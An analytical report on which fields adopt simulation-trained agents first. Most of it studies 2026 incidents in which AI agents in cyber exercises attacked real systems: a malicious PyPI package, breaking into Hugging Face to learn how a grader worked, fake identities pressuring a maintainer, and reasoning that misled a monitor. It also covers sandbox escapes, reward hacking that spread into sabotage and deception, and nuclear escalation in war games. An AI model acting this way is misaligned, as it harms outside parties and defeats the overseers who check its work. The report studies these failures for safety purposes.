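Early use correlates fairly well with having a score and a simulator. Every field in the table that has put a simulation-trained agent to work has at least a partial version of both, and the two fields at the bottom have neither. But this is partly true by definition, since nobody can train an agent in simulation without a simulator and a reward. The table therefore supports the premises about training more than it supports a prediction about adoption.

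Whether a field has an opponent has little relation to how early it put simulation-trained agents to use. Leaving out driving, because of the doubt about Waymo's training, seven of the fields have tested such agents in the real world or put them to work. From earliest to latest operational use, they are trading, balloons, legged robots, coding and cyber operations, with air combat and fusion tied for last because neither has reached operational use. The average position is 4.2 for the three fields with an opponent and 3.9 for the four without.

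There are too few cases to settle the matter, and a single undisclosed one could change the result. If an air force had secretly put such an agent into service before 2017, the averages would be 3.0 and 4.75, and opponents would seem to matter a good deal. Air forces and trading firms both have reasons to keep such agents secret. The cases also aren't independent, since a coding agent has been used for computer break-ins. JPMorgan's LOXM, which puts trading at the top of the list, learned from real trades as well as simulated ones.

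Two other features seem to explain early use better. The products with the most users have drawn on a great deal of human data. Agents also tend to reach real use early where a single mistake does little harm, such as when a balloon drifts off station, an order costs a few dollars more, or a programmer rejects a change. Fighter agents, whose mistakes can kill a pilot, are still in live tests. Self-driving cars took eleven years to go from their first live tests to a public driverless service. But both explanations come from the same few cases, so they need testing on new ones.

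### Whether rivalry speeds adoption

A rival can be an opponent, who tries to defeat the agent at its task, or a competitor, who wants to sell or field a better agent. Waymo and the makers of coding agents have only competitors. If competitors count as rivals, almost every field has one, and rivalry can't explain why some fields come before others. The argument therefore holds only if opponents create more urgency than competitors do.

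US policy gives some reason to think these fields will come first. The Department of War strategy of January 2026 treats slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid use, and it creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In the autumn, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, its planners had near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

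But the same strategy shows why language-model agents are unlikely to reach soldiers first. It sets a target of giving the military the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Even if the department meets that target, civilians will usually have had the models for up to a month.

Another argument is that a military may have less reason to wait until an agent is safe, because the harm falls on an enemy. People injured by a robotaxi can sue, complain to their representatives or stop using the service, while people in an enemy country mostly can't. This is plausible for some weapons, but errors can also harm a military's own side or its allies. CNAS notes that in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how it was guarding against adversaries who manipulate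 autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire, and how it would protect civilians in countries that host US forces.

The law is also looser for military AI. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems intended exclusively for military use, and the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds no global agreement that regulates military AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) finds no binding standards for how militaries design and validate such systems.

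The exclusion could help a company like Saab, but it can't explain much of the table. The Act became law only in 2024, after the first uses in trading and driving, and it doesn't govern the US Air Force's own weapons. Military systems must still comply with the laws of war.

#### What holds militaries back

Militaries also have procedures that most software companies don't. Under US policy, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, in addition to the testing that every weapon goes through, according to the Department of Defense. It is hard to tell how much these reviews delay weapons, because the department has said little about which ones have been under review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum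 of June 2026 ordered the policy to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

Some of the evidence that militaries are in a hurry also shows that they have been slow. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. He advocates faster adoption, so he has a reason to say this. But *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the department was still trying in November 2026 to shorten its "historically lengthy" approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. By then, drones had been a major threat in Ukraine for years.

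A supplier can also refuse to allow some uses of its models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon had already decided to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it responded to the refusal with what the magazine calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

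Bunch and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning needs more data as tasks get larger, and may need more than the department can supply for anything but narrow uses. They also expected a shortage of specialists, because industry pays more, and recommended starting with smaller problems. These technical objections limit the claim more than they refute it, because a dogfight is a narrow task, unlike the whole operations Bunch and colleagues had in mind, and a simulator produces the data for it cheaply.

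Eckersley (2018) saw rivals as a reason for delay. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Eckersley argued that militaries should avoid machine learning wherever an adversary can influence its inputs, until researchers understand how to defend it. An opponent can disguise a vehicle, corrupt training data or create situations the agent has never met. Eckersley recommended starting with logistics, equipment repair and defensive cybersecurity rather than with choosing and attacking targets.

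One of those recommendations fits badly with the rest, because attackers control much of what a network defender sees. But the main argument still looks sound, given how easily a trained adversary beat KataGo. It gives a careful military reason to adopt such agents late, though not all militaries have been careful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed 26 AI-enabled military systems, of which 14 were already deployed by 2024. They include attack drones and software that helps choose targets. The list doesn't include how each system learned, so it isn't evidence that simulation helped.

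On balance, rivalry has led more reliably to funding, experiments and orders to hurry than to the deployment of simulation-trained agents. The use of drones in Ukraine suggests that an ongoing attack speeds deployment far more than the threat of a future one. If so, a major war could quickly move fighter agents from live tests into combat, regardless of peacetime procedures.

### Simulated offices and shops

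Combat, cyber operations and trading may also be losing the advantage that their scores and simulators gave them. Since 2025, AI companies and their suppliers have built many simulated workplaces where language-model agents practise ordinary jobs. The agent gets working copies of an email program, a spreadsheet or an online shop, and a program checks its work.

Researchers were already simulating shopping and customer service before the boom. In 2022 a group at Princeton built WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. Agents were told what to buy and rewarded according to how well their purchases matched the instructions. Agents trained there could also do some shopping on Amazon and eBay. In 2024 the company Sierra released tau-bench, which tests agents by having a language model play a customer of a shop or an airline. When the conversation ends, a program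 compares the shop's or airline's database with the correct final state.

Suppose a customer wants to return an $80 jacket after the deadline, and the shop's policy allows store credit but no refund. Such a check might pass the agent if the database ends up with $80 of credit and no refund. The agent could still pass after being rude to the customer or giving false information about consumer law, because neither changes the database. The check therefore scores part of customer service but leaves out much of what makes it good.

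Even so, scores that cover only part of a job could bring agents into offices early. Suppose that 70% of an accountant's time goes on tasks that a program can check, and an agent takes over all of them. The accountant still has to do the other 30%, but can now serve about 3.3 times as many clients. Accounting would change enormously, even though no agent did the whole job.

Simulated workplaces have a sim-to-real gap too. Their software is easy to copy, as it is in cyber ranges, but customers are as hard to simulate as other traders. In 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models made money on average in a simulated vending business built by Andon Labs. When one of them ran a small real shop in Anthropic's office, it lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. Later models did better. The staff, though not hostile, had their own interests and soon learned what worked on the model,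 so even a shop may have opponents of a sort.

These workplaces also make it harder to say which field comes first. A developer can train the same language model in simulated offices, software projects and cyber ranges, then sell it for all three kinds of work at the same time. Who uses it first depends less on training than on who is willing to give it access to a mailbox, a company's servers or a weapon. CNAS expects more pressure to grant such access as models improve, and thinks doubts about alignment may then replace lack of ability as the main limit on military use.

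## What cyber agents did when exercises reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that language-model agents had attacked real computer systems during exercises, although nobody had decided to use them against real targets. The exercises tested hacking skill, mostly through capture-the-flag tasks. To measure what the models could do, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking.

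### Four exercises with an open connection

In September Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents. In each, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. One outside company had built all the exercises, and none of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
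|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed a public software repository | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on the practice target | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
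| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into a machine, collected passwords and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. According to a document in the exercise, a user at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist. Mythos 5 decided to publish malicious code under that package's name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

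PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside computers had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malicious code. One of the computers leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

The early version of Opus 4.6, by contrast, tried to abandon the task when it detected that it could no longer reach its target, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run.

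Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident. The company later searched about 481 million, including many from training, and found no other case as severe. Such incidents therefore seem to have been rare, though in most of those transcripts the model probably had no open connection that it could have misused.

### From mistaken belief to biased reasoning

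Anthropic's account of the incidents changed between July and September. In July it described the first three as closer to operational failures. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said the open connection had caused the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models regularly referred to the internet as simulated in their written reasoning, which supported this explanation.

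In September Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment:

- **biased reasoning**, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions;
- **recklessness**, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

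A model can be reckless even if its probability estimates are unbiased. When the investigators paused the record of Mythos 5's run and asked how likely its target was to be real, its answer was 5%. Even if that was a fair estimate, an agent that went ahead at those odds in 100 exercises would attack a real target in about five of them. When the investigators asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

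To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed whether the other 27% were real. The investigators asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model was busy with its task. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but it can't explain why the original model called so many of the same outputs simulated.

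The internal research model showed a milder bias. It spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

A strong initial belief is not itself a bias. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model has good reason to expect another one. New evidence should then change the odds according to Bayes' rule:

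odds of a simulation afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if simulated) / P(evidence if real)

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then sees several independent signs, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After three signs the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 that the internet is real. Mythos 5 saw far more than six signs, but it kept taking them as evidence of a better simulation. After finding several real websites, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment."

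An ordinary simulation connected to the real internet by mistake should have seemed much more likely from the start than a perfect copy of the internet. Such a copy would produce all the same signs, but somebody would have had to build it for a single exercise, including the scanners of 15 security companies.

### Rerunning the record with different evidence

Anthropic's most informative method was resampling, which works as follows:

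1. The investigators take the record of an incident up to a chosen action.
2. They edit something in it, for example by adding a sign that a website is real.
3. They run the model from that point many times.
4. Another AI model grades each new run for whether the original model still takes the harmful action.

They then compare the results with reruns from the unedited record. Since the rest of the record is the same, the edit probably caused any large difference.

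The reruns of Mythos 5 started when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way. If Mythos 5 had attacked mainly because it mistakenly believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common.

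Mythos 5 changed course only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the investigators added a line to a program's output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Its beliefs therefore affected its actions, but it apparently had to be nearly certain that it was doing real harm before it would stop.

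Reminding the model of the rules lost much of its effect within three turns. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the most recent message, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

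For Opus 4.7, what mattered was permission. It already knew that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise, because the name matched and the site was reachable. These are the shares of reruns in which it went on to interact with the company's system:

| Change to the record | Any interaction | Attempts to alter data, bypass a login or scan |
|---|---|---|
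| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The internal research model had stopped by itself, but this may have been luck. When the investigators reran it from the point in the record where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of all runs would have stopped within about 120 actions. If the chances weren't independent, some runs might never have stopped.

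In another experiment, the same model's instructions included a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model abandoned the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

Resampling has weaknesses. The edited record still contains the model's earlier harmful actions, which may encourage it to continue. In longer reruns, another AI model also had to make up the outside world's responses. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but the tools for this can produce false explanations.

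### A replica that is itself a simulation

Anthropic also built two new exercises to compare models from the beginning of a task. In one, the only way to capture the flag was to go outside the permitted systems. In the other, models had ordinary software jobs that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking a sandbox's boundary. For the first exercise, the table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person. For the second, it shows the share in which each model tried to escape the sandbox. The models are listed roughly in order of age.

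| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 on severely harmful actions (first column). That pattern looks more like a recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress. Attempted escapes fell more consistently.

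The main limitation is that the replica was a simulation, and in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Some of the supposed people wrote messages that sounded like an AI, which may have helped the models recognise this. The figure of about 30% for the newer models could therefore mean that they would attack real people, or only that they recognised a simulation.

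A low rate is also hard to interpret, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. The AI Security Institute could not rule this out when it tested two Claude models for attempts to sabotage safety research. In Anthropic's replica, the AI system running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise.

Replaying the original incidents gave less consistent results. Opus 5 always declined to go ahead when Anthropic put it at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always continued from the point where the internal research model began attacking neighbouring systems.

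### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, knew they were attacking a real company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

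The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to capture a flag by using a specific flaw in a program. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages, and it asked for help there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

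Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts to see how they had got the flags. They looked for ways to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

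Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack, but had little time to check its classifications. Ninety-seven agents cited getting access to the grader or information about it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would be useful to the other agents.

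The agents often said that their actions were out of bounds. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged this but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such doubts seldom stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering. A few considered telling a human about the hacking, but none did.

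OpenAI had warning of the problem. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the same software store, where they were already leaving one another messages. On 4 July, they used it so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy and approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents were sending messages through it again. At about the same time, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days, so agents with impossible tasks had plenty of time and many other agents running alongside them.

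This investigation has serious limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, couldn't run the main model themselves and had to leave out how training contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could redact non-public information. There was too much material to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and warn that its summaries may be too charitable to those agents.

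### The UK test of Mythos 5

In the British case, the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

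In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently to solve its exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

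AISI could not say when Mythos 5 realised that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test, and called the evidence so far mixed. In about a quarter of its harmful runs in Anthropic's replica, the model took a position in between, accepting that the infrastructure was real but saying that the people were bots or actors.

Anthropic said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had also made several mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no system for monitoring the exercise as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. It then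 stopped the runs within about an hour. Errors in some prompts also made the exercise appear unsolvable within its limits, but agents broke those limits in other runs too, even though they had the instructions they needed.

### Why the agents did it

One explanation is that training had taught the models that they were allowed to attack any machine they could reach. In a properly isolated exercise, every machine an agent can reach belongs to the exercise, so a model never needs to learn that some reachable machines are off limits. Opus 4.7 and the early version of Opus 4.6 both seem to have made the mistake of treating any reachable machine as a permitted target. The early version of Opus 4.6 described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps.

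Anthropic found related behaviour in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or program was simulated. In one case, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, and it should have become more common if training had consistently rewarded it.

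This explanation fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, since those agents said their target was out of bounds. It also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in ordinary software tasks, where it had no assigned target.

Another explanation, which fits more of the evidence, is that the models reasoned towards whatever would let them finish the task. Mythos 5 explained away signs that the systems were real, though fresh copies of it recognised those signs, and the OpenAI agents carried on after admitting that they were out of bounds. Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible or that they thought were impossible. The internal research model was willing to quit when it could do so without penalty, which suggests that pressure to finish was an important part of the problem.

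Anthropic has some experimental evidence that training can create this tendency. It built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its production models on it. None of them attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit faulty scoring attacked in 38% of runs.

Training can also weaken the tendency. Anthropic had developed tasks that a model could not complete legitimately and that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them, then released the second because employees found it more useful. The company now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and added a wider range of such tasks. Biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, averaged about 2.8 in the resulting model and 4.1 in the released Mythos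 5.

That experiment shows a way to reduce biased reasoning but doesn't identify its cause. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in training and found none. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for several models, and the rate did not rise consistently during training.

The remaining explanation is mainly poor containment, which explains how the agents reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and this is surely right. OpenAI's agents could not have built their message board without the shared software store. But in the UK test, all seven models had an open connection, and only two misused it. The difference between those two is uncertain, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left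 behind.

Containment can also depend on the model's honesty. Anthropic tested a monitor on what Mythos 5 did during the incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of it when shown only the model's actions, but only about 1% when also shown its reasoning, because Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

On balance, weak containment made the harm possible, and a tendency to reason towards finishing the task best explains Mythos 5's behaviour and the Hugging Face attack. Opus 4.7 more likely misunderstood what the exercise permitted, since it backed off when it learned it didn't have permission.

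### What the incidents imply for real use

The incidents show that hacking skill carries over from exercises to real systems. The OpenAI agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and Mythos 5 got into a security company's database. But the incidents test the claim about early deployment only indirectly, because they happened during evaluations and nobody had chosen these agents for real work. They also don't show which field will adopt such agents first.

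Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that safeguards on some of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. Both points are less reassuring about military agents. An agent built for offensive missions, as the US Army plans with ECHOTRIBBLE, would be told to attack, and its developers would have to remove or loosen any safeguard that blocks attacks.

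## Which alignment failures appear first, and what they reveal about later ones

If agents reach real use first in combat, cyber operations and trading, the failures that these fields encourage should also appear first. The features these fields share suggest four such failures. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including specification gaming. Opponents search for weaknesses, so they should find ways to exploit some policies, as adversaries did with KataGo. An agent scored only on victory or profit gets no reward for respecting legal and ethical limits that the score leaves out. Once several armies or firms use agents, those agents can do harm together, as the simulated traders did when they learned to collude.

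Flattery, manipulation and disputes over values should appear later. An agent gains from flattering people only when their approval affects its reward, and a dogfighting agent gets the same points whether or not anybody likes it. Disputes over values arise in fields where people disagree about what a good result is, and agents should reach those fields last if the claim is right.

### Chatbots failed first

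The actual order was quite different. These are early cases that affected the public or real computer systems:

| Failure | Expected | Early case | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable policy | Early | ChatGPT users found prompts that got round its safety rules | Late 2022 |
| Manipulation | Late | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife | February 2023 |
| Dispute over values | Late | Google paused Gemini's pictures of people after complaints about historical inaccuracy | February 2024 |
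| Specification gaming | Early | Coding models cheated on the tests that checked their work | Early 2025 |
| Flattery | Late | OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users | April 2025 |
| Missing limits | Early | Agents in cyber exercises attacked real companies | Disclosed in 2026 |
| Harmful interaction | Early | OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 |

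The failures that should come late under this claim had all appeared more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Even the ones that should come early mostly appeared first in chatbots and coding. For specification gaming, CNAS singles out OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, two general-purpose models from early 2025.

The flattery counts especially against the prediction because it came from training on a score. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

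Chatbot companies used thumbs-up ratings as a score because a computer can count them instantly, and the result was specification gaming with approval as the measure. Almost any task can be scored if developers accept a poor enough measure. The claim that simulation-trained agents will reach real use first in combat, cyber operations and trading assumes that fields without a good score will have to wait for one, but chatbot companies went ahead with a bad one.

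Failures also tend to appear first in the systems people use most. A chatbot that misbehaves once in a million conversations would do so a thousand times a day if people held a billion conversations with it daily. An agent that failed once in a million flights would almost certainly not fail in any of the X-62A's 21 test flights.

The prediction fits the evidence better if it covers only agents that learned much of their skill in simulation. The cyber incidents and cheating on coding tests are the kinds of failure it describes, but coding has no opponent. There is also no public case of a trained fighter agent gaming its score in flight, though an air force would have little reason to publish one.

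### Whether cheating on tests spreads

An early failure matters much more if it changes how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a language model a few ways to cheat on coding tests, either through its instructions or by training it on invented articles. One cheat makes the program exit with a success signal before any test runs. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked, and tested it on unrelated tasks.

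As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people, help malicious users and sabotage safety research. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear safe while hiding those goals.

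A likely explanation is that language models learn about cheating from human writing, where people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways. A model that learns to cheat may then behave more like those people in general. If so, changing what the cheating means should keep dishonesty from spreading to other behavior, even if the model cheats just as often.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. In some runs, the model was also told that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. The misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In the five runs where the model learned to cheat without inoculation prompting, it scored between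 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, models still cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that misalignment spread much less when they repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. In one test, the model plays a trading assistant that will gain influence if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent the evidence. After learning to cheat, one small model framed the colleague in 71% of runs. But results varied widely between models and tests, and the most misaligned models in the main runs with hints in the prompt had an average misalignment rate of only 4–6% across all the tests.

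In another experiment in 2026, researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a much wider variety of coding tasks and didn't tell them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both showed almost no misalignment on the Anthropic experiment's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed one, as it had before training. The researchers then told GPT-OSS during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model. It kept cheating but still became no worse in other ways.

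| Experiment | Models | How they learned about the cheats | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Instructions or invented articles | Strong |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions | Clear |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Instructions, invented articles or both | Inconsistent |
| Varied coding tasks | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | By trial and error | Almost none |

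The difference may arise because instructions and articles about reward hacking present it as a single trait, which the model can then associate with bad character. A model that discovers cheats by itself may just learn a collection of useful tricks. The variety of cheats could also matter, since a model that always uses the same two or three might more easily come to treat cheating as part of its character. Neither explanation has much direct evidence.

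The starting model probably also matters. Misalignment spread little in GPT-OSS 120b at either laboratory, and it even fell in one of Golechha and colleagues' set-ups. But the model does become broadly misaligned when researchers train it to imitate bad examples. Training one model twice on the same tasks, with and without a description of the cheats, would help separate these explanations.

A measure of misalignment can also miss a partial change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on their main measure, but an internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active.

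Models that learn to cheat on one scored task seem more likely to cheat on others than to become malicious. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, in which models that had learned one exploit generally found others more quickly. In a cyber agent, this tendency is dangerous even without malice. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how a test was graded.

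#### Why a flight-control network is different

A small network that flies an aircraft can't fail the way MacDiarmid and colleagues' model did. Its inputs are positions and speeds and its outputs are control movements, so it can't lie to an engineer or sabotage a safety study. If it learns to win by dipping below the minimum altitude when the simulator fails to deduct points, it may well do the same in other fights, but it has no concept of cheating to connect this with other kinds of misconduct.

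Inoculation prompting tells a language model during training that a cheat is allowed, which changes what the model learns from using it. This can't work on a flight-control network, which doesn't process language. The network's failures can still kill people, but they are limited to flying. An aircraft that combined such a network with a language model for planning could have both these failures and the language model's broader ones.

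### Language models in war games

Escalation is a good test of whether a model respects limits that winning doesn't require. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides privately assessed the crisis and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

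| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. None of the three models chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Newer models have since replaced all three.

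GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the difference. Still, anyone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it very restrained.

The most recent large test gives much lower figures. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, in many versions, with each question asked five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers.

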